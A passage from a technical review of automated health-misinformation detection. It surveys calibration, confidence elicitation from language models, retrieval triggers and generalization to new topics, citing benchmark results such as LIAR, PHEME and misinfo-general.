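KMeans-Proxy has a better chance than distance alone, because it also compares labels. If the bleach post lies nearest to a cluster of false cures and the classifier calls it "reliable", the method rejects it. But the clusters and the classifier use the same features. If those features mostly capture tone, a soberly worded bleach post will lie among health agencies' announcements, and both the cluster and the classifier will label it "reliable".

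The explanation fits better when the topic is absent from the training data, such as a new virus or a drug with an unfamiliar name. An unfamiliarity score might well flag posts about such a topic, and the platform could send those posts to human reviewers. But the score would flag true posts as readily as false ones. "The drug shortens the illness" and "The drug prolongs the illness" differ by one word and could get almost the same score, whichever is true. In the first weeks of an outbreak, the classifier might therefore leave nearly all posts about the new disease to the reviewers.

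## The view that judging health claims takes medical knowledge or evidence

The sentence "Adults can take up to 4 grams of paracetamol a day" matches standard guidance. Changing 4 to 14 makes the stated limit a dangerous overdose, but the tone, the topic and nearly all the words stay the same. A classifier that relies only on these features gives both versions almost the same score, so it gets one of them wrong. If true and false sentences of this kind were equally common, the only calibrated score would be 0.5. On this view, nothing could justify a score of 0.99 for the bleach post, because tone and vocabulary don't show what bleach does in the body.

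The correct label for the same wording can also change over time, as it did for advice against face masks. Rescaling the logits, removing shortcuts or measuring unfamiliarity would not supply the missing facts, which have to come from what a language model learned in pre-training or from evidence provided with the claim. As this view predicts, the detectors that Wan and colleagues tested did little better than guessing when true and false statements had the same form.

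### Perplexity as a sign of falsehood

In 2020, Lee, Bang and colleagues, in *Misinformation Has High Perplexity*, proposed a way to give a detector medical knowledge without any labelled training claims. They reasoned that a false claim combines words that rarely occur together in truthful text. In their example, a language model supplied with truthful text continues "5G communication transmits" with "information" at a probability of 0.7 and with "COVID-19" at 0.0002. Perplexity combines such probabilities over a sentence of $n$ tokens:

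$$\text{PPL} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}\right)^{1/n}$$

If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. The method has three steps:

1. For each claim, find similar sentences in research papers on coronaviruses, discard unreliable or useless ones, and keep the best three.
2. Train GPT-2, a language model from before the pandemic, on the sentences collected for all the claims.
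3. Compute the perplexity of each claim and label it false if the result exceeds a threshold.

The claim that COVID-19 spreads mainly through respiratory droplets had a perplexity of 5.8, compared with 146 for the claim that home remedies can cure or prevent the disease.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on 142 medical statements about COVID-19, including one that drinking a bleach solution prevents infection. It was 75.4% accurate, while four classifiers trained on other fact-checking data reached between 42% and 65%. Always answering "false" would have scored 71%, because 101 of the statements were false. On 340 mostly political claims, the method was 74.4% accurate, below the 77% from always answering "false". Perplexity was therefore only slightly informative about the medical claims.

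The method should do worst on popular myths. Perplexity measures how predictable a sentence is, and frequent repetition makes a sentence predictable whether or not it is true. GPT-2's training data contained no pandemic myths, but a later model's data would contain the bleach claim many times, in hoaxes and in articles debunking them. Lee and colleagues did not test this, but they observed a related error. For the false claim that ibuprofen worsens COVID-19, the best evidence was a sentence reporting no evidence that it does. That sentence contradicts the claim but repeats most of its words, so it made the claim more predictable.

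### GPT-4 and statements without enough context

With larger language models, researchers could ask for a verdict directly. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, with a RoBERTa classifier trained on LIAR, a collection of nearly 13,000 short political statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. On a different English collection, GPT-4 was 67.8% accurate with no training for the task, compared with 47.5% for RoBERTa and 54.7% for an earlier system trained on that collection.

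Pelrine and colleagues also built LIAR-New from 1,957 later PolitiFact statements. Three annotators decided whether each statement gave enough context to judge it. They labelled 927 statements possible, 581 hard and 449 impossible. A report that "the senator" called the earth flat, for example, is impossible to check without knowing which senator. The macro-F1 scores, with the better of two RoBERTa versions, were these:

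| Statements | GPT-4 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Possible to judge | 73.7 | 57.3 |
| Hard to judge | 68.8 | 60.9 |
| Impossible to judge | 58.5 | 71.5 |

RoBERTa did best on the statements that nobody could judge from their text. Pelrine and colleagues suggest that it used patterns specific to PolitiFact's data, which would again be a shortcut. GPT-4 did best on the statements where knowledge could help. Its overall accuracy was 81%, but about 85% of the statements were false, so labelling every statement false would have been more accurate.

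A second prompt allowed GPT-4 to answer 0.5 if it was uncertain or the statement lacked context. It gave that answer for 906 statements in LIAR-New, including about two thirds of the impossible ones, three fifths of the hard ones and a quarter of the possible ones. On the rest, its macro-F1 was 76.8, 8 points higher than when it had to classify every statement. On LIAR, it answered 0.5 for 914 statements, nearly three quarters of the test set, and its accuracy on the others was 14 points above the best result for the full set.

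The pattern of refusals suggests that GPT-4 could often detect missing context. But the gains overstate the benefit, because they compare results on an easier subset of statements with results on the full set. When Pelrine and colleagues repeated their LIAR test with a version of GPT-4 released three months later, accuracy with the same prompt fell from 66.5% to 56.0%. A threshold or temperature fitted to one version may therefore be wrong for the next.

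### Three ways to get confidence from a language model

A general-purpose language model has no output reserved for "reliable" or "false", so developers have to obtain its confidence indirectly.

The first method uses token probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including "true" and "false". Suppose that, after a question about the bleach post, it gives "false" 0.90, "true" 0.06 and all other tokens 0.04. Dividing 0.90 by 0.96, the sum for "true" and "false", gives a P(false) of 0.94. Some companies do not reveal these probabilities. They also stop being a useful measure of confidence if the model writes out its reasoning first because, as Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, once the reasoning has named an answer, the final token mostly repeats it.

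Asking the model to state a percentage works with any system, but the numbers are coarse. In one of the tests by Michael and colleagues, 91% of the percentages from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61% for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

The remaining method is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and count how often the answers agree. If eight of ten answers call the bleach post false, P(false) is 0.8. This takes ten times the computation, and it fails when the model makes the same mistake every time.

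In *Combining Confidence Elicitation and Sample-based Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Misinformation Mitigation*, Rivera, Godbout and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rate each LIAR statement ten times on a scale from 0 (false) to 100 (true), and used the ratings' average distance from 50 as a measure of confidence. In a separate prompt, they showed the model its own verdict and explanation and asked how certain it was. The final confidence score weighted the ratings measure at 0.9 and the stated certainty at 0.1. Its ECE was 0.076, compared with 0.139 for the ratings alone and 0.260 for stated certainty alone.

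The combination had a low ECE, but its Brier score was worse than that of the ratings alone, at 0.334 compared with 0.291. GPT-4 was right about 67% of the time, and at that accuracy a well-calibrated confidence should score about 0.22 or less, so the low ECE is hard to reconcile with the Brier score. The average distance from 50 is also a poor measure of agreement. If five ratings were 0 and five were 100, the answers would completely contradict each other, but the confidence would be at its maximum. Pelrine and colleagues had reached an ECE of 0.059 by applying Platt scaling to GPT-4's ratings.

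### Why post-training can harm calibration

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token, and log loss rewards it for matching the true frequencies. Developers then post-train it as an assistant, using example answers and people's preferences between answers. Preferences do not reward matching frequencies. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites two findings on how this causes overconfidence. The reward models that stand in for human raters tend to favour confident answers whether or not they are right, and training on preferences concentrates probability on one answer.

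Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six open models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, before and after post-training. Average accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, while ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.22. The models' chat format, which marks who is speaking, accounted for only about 0.03 of the 0.16 increase in ECE. ECE rose much less for the largest Llama model (from 0.06 to 0.11) than for the smallest Gemma model (from 0.06 to 0.42).

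They then tested whether confidence depends on who appears to have given an answer. The models rated the same answers twice, once presented as their own earlier reply and once as part of the user's message. Their confidence in their "own" answers was higher by an average of 16 points when measured by token probability, 18 points as a stated percentage and 27 points on a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was also more confident in its "own" answers, by 8 to 22 points. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the difference for the six open models was smaller, at 8 to 11 points.

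This suggests that a fact-checking system could simply present the model's verdict as someone else's before asking how confident the model is in it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this improved calibration. But the models rated all four options for each question, and three were always wrong, so any change that lowered confidence for all four would have helped. The confidence scores for right and wrong answers also overlapped heavily. Like temperature scaling, the method therefore seems to correct the scale of the scores more than it helps them distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

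### Plain falsehoods and hard questions

The bleach post contradicts basic medical knowledge, while most doctors may be unable to answer a question about a rare syndrome. A model's poor calibration on specialist questions therefore doesn't show that it would be overconfident about the bleach post.

In a study by Michael and colleagues with a preregistered analysis, 11 language models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. The gap depended strongly on difficulty. The models were overconfident on hard logic puzzles and mostly underconfident on school-level science questions. In another test, the models guessed a person's age at death from sex and current age, and estimated the chance that the guess was within a given margin. For a margin of one year, their average confidence was 34% and the true probability was 10%. For a margin of 20 years, their average confidence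 was 81% and the true probability was 92%.

People show the same pattern, because their confidence changes less than their accuracy as questions get harder. If this pattern holds for health claims, a capable model should be slightly underconfident on easy claims, such as those about bleach, and overconfident on hard ones, such as those about rare syndromes. But Michael and colleagues did not test health claims, and a claim that is easy for a doctor could be hard for a small model.

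Balloli, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *RELIANCE*, tested language models on everyday health advice. They searched TikTok with 56 questions about pregnancy and the period around it, and collected the first six videos for each. Clinicians judged the health statements in the transcripts. The final dataset contains 409 statements on which at least two clinicians agreed, of which about 70% were accurate and 16% harmful. The clinicians judged a claim that vegetables make a baby smarter to be inaccurate but harmless, and an advertisement for a "fertility cocktail" to be harmful.

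| Model | Accuracy on single statements | Accuracy on whole videos |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 87.3% | 84.2% |
| MedGemma-27B (specialised in medicine) | 80.3% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.2% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.2% | 66.9% |

Three of the four models did only moderately better than calling everything accurate, which would score about 70% on statements and about 59% on videos. Finding an error in a long transcript was harder for all four than checking a statement already picked out. For harm, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-14B scored 81% and 82% on single statements, slightly below the 84% they would have scored by calling every statement harmless. Balloli and colleagues found that the models' stated confidence was generally well calibrated, with Gemini-2.5-Flash and MedGemma the best calibrated.

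These results support the idea that knowledge helps, since the strongest general model did best. They also show that medical specialisation alone isn't enough. All four models are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, so current systems would probably be more accurate. Many of the statements are also subtler than the bleach claim, and the clinicians disagreed about some, such as one about whether hot baths are dangerous in pregnancy.

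### Confidence when the right answer is missing

A model with medical knowledge should also be able to identify questions it cannot answer. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested this with 500 four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams. In one experiment, they added warnings that clinical details might be incomplete. In another, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The last three columns of the table refer to the second experiment.

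| Model | Accuracy, original questions | Confidence, original questions | Chose "insufficient information" | Confidence | Wrong with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 0.81 | 19% | 0.69 | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 0.91 | 38% | 0.86 | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 0.90 | 37% | 0.87 | 42% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75% | 0.91 | 16% | 0.97 | 83% |
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 0.99 | 24% | 1.00 | 76% |

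The warnings hardly changed the models' confidence. Tahermazandarani and colleagues read this as a failure to account for uncertainty, but the questions still contained all their original details. Accuracy also stayed about the same, so there was little reason for confidence to fall.

The second experiment is more informative. No model chose "insufficient information" more than 38% of the time, and the two small open models were at least as confident after the right answer was removed as before. GPT-5 rarely chose the new option, but its confidence fell by 12 points and it made the fewest confident errors. A platform that acted only on high-confidence answers would therefore be safer with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o chose "insufficient information" twice as often.

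Even so, the new option, "insufficient information", was not quite accurate, because the clinical information was still complete and the accurate response would have been "none of these". A model that knew the right answer might therefore have rejected that option and picked the closest alternative. The experiment shows how models behave when every available choice is flawed. A two-label classifier also has only flawed choices when a claim is partly true or impossible to judge.

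### Searching only when the model is in doubt

Claim verification usually begins with a search for evidence, but searching takes time, costs money, and can turn up misleading pages. Some systems therefore search only when the model's confidence is low.

Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, base this decision on two measurements. Their method, PCC, works as follows:

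1. It takes the model's token probabilities for a true and a false verdict. The difference between them is the certainty, $\tau$. If the two likeliest tokens both express the same verdict, $\tau$ is set to 1.
2. It has the model write several explanations on the assumption that the claim is true, and several on the assumption that it is false.
3. A second model estimates how likely each pair of explanations is to be contradictory. The consistency, $\gamma$, is one minus the average of these estimates.
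4. The harmonic mean of $\tau$ and $\gamma$ gives the overall confidence, which is low if either is low.

A model with firm knowledge about bleach should generate explanations that it is poisonous, whichever assumption the prompt makes, so its consistency would be high. A model without that knowledge might generate arguments for whichever side the prompt assumes. A certainty of 0.98 and a consistency of 0.40 give an overall confidence of only 0.57.

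If the model is both certain and consistent, the system answers without searching. If the model is certain but inconsistent, the system looks up the points on which the model's explanations conflict. If the model is consistent but uncertain, it identifies what information is missing and then searches for it. If the model is neither certain nor consistent, the system searches repeatedly until it has enough evidence.

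On SciFact, the collection of claims from research papers, Gemini-2.5-Pro's ECE was 0.129 with PCC and 0.235 with stated confidence. With GPT-4o, the full system reached F1 scores of 0.72 for true claims and 0.62 for false ones, compared with 0.69 and 0.58 for an earlier system that uses stated confidence to decide when to search. With the small model Mistral-7B, however, the score for false claims fell from 0.57 to 0.53. PCC is usually a better trigger for searching than stated confidence, but it leaves considerable calibration error. It would also miss myths that a model has learned thoroughly, because the model would be certain and give consistent explanations, so the system would answer without checking.

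*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with medical questions. The language model Qwen2.5-32B answered 500 questions from each of three collections, first without evidence and then with five retrieved documents. The paper measured the model's confidence as the difference in probability between its two most likely answers.

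| Questions | Accuracy without evidence | Accuracy with evidence | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.78 |
| General health and biology | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.89 |
| Specialist medicine | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.51 |

Confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well where evidence made little difference, but it was useless on the specialist questions, where evidence helped most. The researchers tried every confidence threshold for retrieving evidence in steps of 0.05, and the best result on the specialist questions came from retrieving it every time. Stated confidence and agreement across five samples did no better on a subset of 200 questions. Several corrections, including two adapted from research on distribution shift, raised the AUROC to 0.507 at most.

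She and colleagues describe these AUROCs as calibration, but AUROC measures ranking. The low value is less surprising given that the model scored barely above the 10% expected from guessing on the ten-option specialist questions. When a model is mostly guessing, its correct answers are mostly due to chance, which no confidence score can predict. The search trigger also didn't need a good ranking. A calibrated model's confidence would have averaged about 0.15 on these questions, so almost any threshold would have led to a search.

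The same study's results for five newer models are harder to explain by guessing. They correctly answered 31% to 58% of 200 specialist questions. The AUROC of their stated confidence was 0.61 for Qwen3.7-Plus and between 0.41 and 0.54 for the other four. On the licensing exam, three of the five had AUROCs above 0.8. The other two were close to 0.5, but those figures rest on only 8 and 18 wrong answers. She and colleagues recommend always retrieving evidence when nobody knows how well a model's confidence works in a given field. That seems sensible for medical claims, as long as the evidence is good.

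### Missing, weak and misread evidence

Good evidence can help a classifier a great deal. Pelrine and colleagues gave GPT-4 the PolitiFact article about each statement in LIAR-New, with the final verdict removed. Macro-F1 was 90.7, compared with 60.5 to 68.8 for an earlier version of GPT-4 without the article. This difference is larger than any they obtained by changing the prompt. But each article was certain to be relevant and still contained the journalist's analysis. A platform would first have to find such an article, and nobody may have written one about a new rumour.

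Critics of claim verification can reply that it only replaces the problem of judging a claim with the problem of finding evidence. Evidence may not exist yet, as with a new disease or a remedy that nobody has studied. The lack of a study doesn't show that a remedy fails, so the correct output is "not enough information", which a system limited to "reliable" and "false" cannot give. Adding a third label only partly solves this, because a model can learn to predict that label from the wrong signal, such as the empty evidence field in SciFact.

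Weak or irrelevant evidence can also lower accuracy. In She and colleagues' test on general health and biology, accuracy fell by 1.4 points with documents retrieved from training material for the licensing exam. When Balloli and colleagues let Gemini-2.5-Flash search the web, its accuracy didn't change on single statements and fell by 3.7 points on whole videos. They suspect that searches for unusual statements led to untrustworthy pages. But with only 30 samples, that drop is about one item, so the test shows neither a benefit nor a harm. The effect of evidence quality is clearer in Lee and colleagues' test on medical claims, where removing poor sentences from the evidence raised macro-F1 from 56.3 to 69.8.

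Finally, a model can misread good evidence, as in the ibuprofen example, where the evidence contradicted the claim in nearly the same words. Even with the same PolitiFact articles, an older version of GPT-4 reached a macro-F1 of only 78.7, compared with 90.6 for a later version.

Each of these problems affects what the confidence means. A verifier estimates whether a claim is true given a particular piece of evidence, so its score takes the quality of that evidence for granted. Suppose a verifier is 97% sure that a web page shows a remedy to work, but pages of this kind are sound only 80% of the time. If claims on the unsound pages are as likely to be false as true, the probability that the remedy works is

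$$0.8 \times 0.97 + 0.2 \times 0.5 \approx 0.88$$

We would expect most claims on an unsound page to be false if the site sells the remedy. If only one in ten is true, the probability drops to about 0.80. The verifier could be perfectly calibrated on evidence from medical journals and still be overconfident on pages from the open web.

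## Whether confidence stays reliable on unseen topics

A health detector will eventually be used on a topic absent from its labelled training data, such as a new disease or a newly fashionable remedy. The four explanations for overconfidence predict different results in that case. If the logits are only on the wrong scale, confidence should be about as reliable on the new topic as on the old ones. If the detector relies on shortcuts, its confidence should become much less reliable when the topic brings new sources and writing styles. A detector that cannot detect unfamiliar input should stay confident when its confidence ought to drop. One that lacks medical knowledge should do little better than chance on claims whose facts it never learned.

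Most studies of new topics measure accuracy or a similar score, but a classifier can become less accurate without becoming less well calibrated.

### Accuracy and calibration can fail separately

Suppose a detector judges 1,000 claims on familiar topics. It gives 800 plain claims a confidence of 0.95 and 200 hard ones a confidence of 0.60, and it is right at those rates. On new topic A, the same two kinds of claim occur, but 800 are hard and 200 are plain. On new topic B, the claims are full of official vocabulary, so the detector gives all 1,000 a confidence of 0.99, but it is right on 880.

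| | Familiar topics | New topic A | New topic B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Average confidence | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Errors | 120 | 330 | 120 |
| Errors with confidence of 0.9 or more | 40 | 10 | 120 |

On topic A, accuracy falls by 21 points, but the detector stays calibrated because its confidence falls by the same amount. On topic B, the detector loses no accuracy but makes twelve times as many high-confidence errors as on topic A. A platform that acts automatically when confidence reaches 0.9 would make fewer mistakes on topic A, although it would have to send four fifths of the claims to human reviewers.

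A fall in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that confidence has become unreliable, unless accuracy drops below the lowest confidence the detector can give, which is 0.5 with two labels. ECE is always at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so readers can estimate how confident a study's models were from their reported accuracy and ECE.

### Same topic, different collection

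Some studies with "generalization" in the title don't test new topics. Wahle, Ashok and colleagues (2022) compared 15 transformers on five COVID-19 datasets in *Testing the Generalization of Neural Language Models for COVID-19 Misinformation Detection*. They trained each model on 80% of a dataset and tested it on the other 20%. The best macro-F1 scores ranged from 0.96 on CoAID to 0.58 on a set of tweets with 17 labels. These results show that one type of model can learn several tasks, but not that a model trained on one task can do another. *A Multi-Branch Feature Fusion Approach for Health Misinformation Detection and Propagation* (2026) reports an accuracy of 99% on COVID19-FNIR and 80% on a monkeypox dataset, and cautions that the near-perfect scores don't guarantee performance outside the dataset.

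A developer facing a new disease may have plenty of unlabelled text about it but few labelled claims, and could use that text to pre-train the language model further. Wahle and colleagues tried this with abstracts of coronavirus research. RoBERTa's score rose on two of the five datasets (from 0.64 to 0.78 on tweets about a drug treatment, for example) and fell on the other three. They found no general advantage for models with pandemic pre-training. Abstracts may be poor preparation for tweets, but the result suggests that further pre-training on text about a disease is unlikely to be enough for a detector to handle rumours about it.

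Kolluri, Liu and Murthy (2022), in *COVID-19 Misinformation Detection*, tested models on two collections of COVID-19 items that they had gathered themselves. A BERT-type model trained only on CoAID was 96.6% accurate on the first collection, which has about 7,000 items from the summer of 2020. The best accuracy on the second collection, which runs to June 2022, was 94.6%. An LSTM was 93% accurate on held-out CoAID items and 75% accurate on the first new collection.

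The 96.6% is weaker evidence than it looks that a detector can cope with new data, because the test changed the outlets and the dates but kept the topic and the link between source and label. In both collections, as in COVID19-FNIR, the false items came from Poynter and the true ones from news outlets, and CoAID has a similar split. One "true" item is a headline about the England cricket captain, and one "false" item describes a video of a woman eating bat soup, so a model can separate them without using any facts about COVID-19.

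When a new collection doesn't preserve that link, performance can fall sharply even on the same topic. In *Auditing and Robustifying COVID-19 Misinformation Datasets via Anticontent Sampling*, Yoo and KhudaBukhsh (2023) trained BERT separately on four COVID-19 datasets. The CoAID model's F1 score for misinformation was 91 on CoAID and between 12 and 77 on four other COVID-19 datasets. Suprem and Pu found a similar drop across their nine datasets. If a study changes both the topic and the dataset, the change of topic may therefore not explain the whole loss.

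### New events and a new disease

PHEME allows a cleaner test, because all its tweets come from one project and concern nine separate news events. In *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection*, Pelrine, Danovitch and Rabbany (2021) used tweets from the five largest events, labelled true, false or unverified. RoBERTa had a macro-F1 of 87.7 when they split the tweets at random into training and test sets. It scored 29.0, about what guessing would give, when they trained it on four events and tested it on the fifth, the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*.

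The other eight language models scored between 24 and 37 on the new event. BERT-Tiny, the smallest, scored highest of these, though it had been 20 points behind RoBERTa on the random split. Scores on familiar events were therefore almost useless for predicting scores on the new one. An earlier system that learned several related tasks together did better, with 51.3. Each model had only one run on the new event, so the differences between them mean little, but the overall drop is too large to be chance.

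The random split was probably too easy. PHEME's labels belong to stories, and many tweets repeat the same story, so a classifier can memorize which stories were false. Pelrine and colleagues found another cue in two other collections, Twitter15 and Twitter16. The first digits of a tweet's ID give its approximate posting time. A simple model given only three digits reached a macro-F1 of 80 on Twitter15, where guessing among the four labels gives 25. In Twitter16, the word "Steve" strongly predicted falsehood because the dataset contains one false story about Steve Jobs 17 times in nearly the same words.

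In *Contrastive Domain Adaptation for Early Misinformation Detection*, Yue, Zeng and colleagues (2022) simulated the start of the pandemic by training RoBERTa on five datasets from before COVID-19 and testing it on three about the disease. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on true items and accuracy on false items, for which guessing always gives 0.50.

| Test dataset | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on older datasets (average of five) | After adaptation |
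|---|---|---|---|
| CoAID | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| CONSTRAINT | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| AntiVax | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

On average, the older datasets were almost useless. The exception was LIAR, a collection of short political statements, which gave 0.69 on CoAID and 0.73 on CONSTRAINT but only 0.51 on AntiVax. Yue and colleagues attribute LIAR's success on CONSTRAINT to the fact that both datasets consist of short texts. A collection of news articles averaging 739 tokens gave 0.51 on CONSTRAINT, whose posts average 33 tokens. In that comparison, the topic, source, length and labelling method all changed together.

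The last column of the table shows a method for adapting a detector to a new topic:

1. The old detector labels the new posts.
2. Vector scaling corrects the logits, so that the proportions of true and false fit the new topic better.
3. Posts whose corrected confidence is below a threshold, set between 0.6 and 0.8, drop out.
4. The detector trains on the old data and the remaining new posts together. An extra penalty pulls posts with the same label closer together in its features, whichever topic they come from, and pushes true and false ones apart.

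The improvement suggests that the detector's confident labels on the new topic were right often enough to learn from. But the method also needs labelled posts, because Yue and colleagues fitted the correction in step 2 on labelled validation examples from the new dataset. A platform may have none in the first weeks of an outbreak. In one case, adapting from FEVER to CoAID lowered balanced accuracy from 0.55 to 0.52.

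The same study gives reason to doubt some of the results of Kolluri and colleagues. Kolluri and colleagues report accuracies as low as 30% for models trained only on GossipCop, a collection of celebrity news, and take this as a sign that general data are of limited use. In their table, about three quarters of the GossipCop articles are labeled false, whereas Yue and colleagues count about three quarters as true. If Kolluri and colleagues also trained on swapped labels, their 30% would correspond to 70% with the correct labels.

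### Why COVID-19 did no harm in a large news benchmark

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, reached a very different result. Their benchmark, misinfo-general, contains 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers, dating from 2017 to 2022. Each article takes its label, reliable or unreliable, from its publisher's rating by Media Bias/Fact Check. Verhoeven and colleagues trained a DeBERTa classifier several times, each time leaving out a different part of the data, and measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a correlation between predicted and true labels:

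$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

$TP$ and $TN$ count the unreliable and reliable articles, respectively, that the classifier labels correctly. $FP$ counts the reliable articles it labels unreliable, and $FN$ counts the unreliable articles it labels reliable. Guessing gives an MCC of 0, and perfect classification gives 1.

| Left out of the training data | MCC on familiar kinds of article | MCC on what was left out |
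|---|---|---|
| Articles about COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Publishers of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| The smallest topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| The publishers with the fewest articles | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Publishers rated "questionable source" | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |

The classifier did no worse on COVID-19 than on familiar events. It lost 0.08 on unseen topics and about 0.10 on unseen publishers, but 0.19 on left-leaning publishers and 0.37 on right-leaning ones.

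Much of the contrast with PHEME comes from how the two datasets are labelled. Misinfo-general labels an article "unreliable" based on its publisher, and the same publishers wrote about COVID-19 and other topics. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that established publishers covered the pandemic in much the same way as earlier events. A classifier that had learned their style could therefore still work on pandemic articles. PHEME's labels depend on whether a particular rumour turned out to be true, and learning the style of tweets about earlier events does little to help a classifier predict that.

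The large losses occur where the kind of publisher changes. Part of the loss on right-leaning publishers may also come from label shift. Unreliable right-leaning publishers are far more common in the data than unreliable left-leaning ones, so excluding right-leaning publishers from training leaves mostly reliable articles. The "questionable" publishers pose a different problem because many of them imitate reliable news, according to Verhoeven and colleagues. Pseudoscience is easier to recognise because its subjects are distinctive. This is mildly encouraging for detecting false health claims, but a sober article that gives one wrong dose would belong with the imitators.

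The classifier was not simply memorising publishers. Verhoeven and colleagues masked names and other identifying text, and a model trained to name each article's publisher reached an MCC of only 0.18. But variety in the training data mattered a great deal. When they kept only the largest publisher in each category, the loss on unseen publishers grew from 0.1 to an average of 0.5, even though the training set still held hundreds of thousands of articles. Many health datasets are closer to this narrow version, such as CONSTRAINT, whose true posts come from 14 accounts.

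The benchmark also measures publishers' reputations more than the truth of their claims. Verhoeven and colleagues read 157 articles from different kinds of publisher and judged 30 of them not credible. Of these, 26 came from questionable or conspiracy publishers, so the labels are related to credibility, but many articles labelled "unreliable" contain nothing clearly wrong. A detector's score could therefore hold steady on COVID-19 articles even if the detector can't judge whether a new remedy works.

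These studies suggest that a change of subject does less damage than a change in who is writing or in what the labels mean. This fits the shortcut explanation better than the idea that unfamiliar words are the main problem. The knowledge explanation fits the collapse on PHEME as well as the shortcut explanation does, because no detector could have learned from older events what happened at *Charlie Hebdo*.

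### Calibration of transformers on new data

None of these scores measures whether the detectors became less confident as they became less accurate. The best-known evidence on that comes from other language tasks. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) trained BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks and tested both models on familiar data and on data from elsewhere. In the first task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. It is trained on sentences from image captions and then tested on sentences from many genres. In the second, it decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, first with questions from Quora and then with tweets. In the third, it picks the most plausible of four continuations of a text, and the new data are a version of the task designed to be hard for language models.

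| Task | Model | Accuracy, familiar → new | ECE, familiar → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it follow? | BERT | 90.0% → 73.5% | 2.5% → 7.0% |
| | RoBERTa | 91.2% → 78.8% | 1.9% → 3.6% |
| Same meaning? | BERT | 90.3% → 87.6% | 2.7% → 8.5% |
| | RoBERTa | 91.1% → 86.7% | 2.3% → 9.6% |
| Best continuation | BERT | 79.4% → 34.5% | 2.5% → 12.6% |
| | RoBERTa | 82.5% → 41.7% | 1.8% → 11.9% |

In the table, a larger drop in accuracy does not always come with a larger rise in calibration error. RoBERTa lost 12 points of accuracy on the first task, but its ECE rose by less than 2. On the second task, it lost only 4 points of accuracy, but its ECE rose by 7.

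On the third task, RoBERTa's average confidence must have been at least 80.7% on the familiar data and at most 53.6% on the new data, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Its confidence therefore fell by at least 27 points, while its accuracy fell by 41. An older network without pre-training did much worse on the new data, with an accuracy of 32% and an ECE of 40%. Desai and Durrett fairly conclude that pre-trained models are much better calibrated on new data than their predecessors, but the pre-trained models' ECE still increased by a factor of two to seven.

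Later studies qualify the result. *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration* (Dan and Roth, 2021) repeated the first two tasks with smaller relatives of BERT. On familiar captions, the smallest model (4 million parameters) had an ECE of 2.6%, and standard BERT (110 million) had 2.7%. On the mixed genres, the figures were 19.6% and 7.3%. A developer who checked calibration only on familiar data would have seen no reason to prefer the larger model. Parameter count isn't the whole explanation, because ALBERT, which has 12 million parameters but as many layers as BERT, had an ECE of 8.4% on the mixed genres. With Quora questions and tweets, the gap between the smallest model and BERT was only about one percentage point.

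*Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2022) compared five families of models on three tasks, including one that moved from film reviews to restaurant reviews. All five were less well calibrated on the new data, and XLNet had the largest increase in ECE. Larger versions again did better on new data, though they were often slightly worse on familiar data. Models that made more errors on new data also tended to have higher calibration error there, although neither problem implies the other.

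Fine-tuning can also harm a model's calibration before any shift occurs. *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) reports that a BERT classifier was more miscalibrated on 20 Newsgroups than an older convolutional network, and attributes this to such models having too many parameters. Desai and Durrett's tasks had far more training examples, with over half a million for the captions. Health datasets with a few thousand posts are closer in size to 20 Newsgroups, so a typical health detector may have a higher ECE than the low values in the table above.

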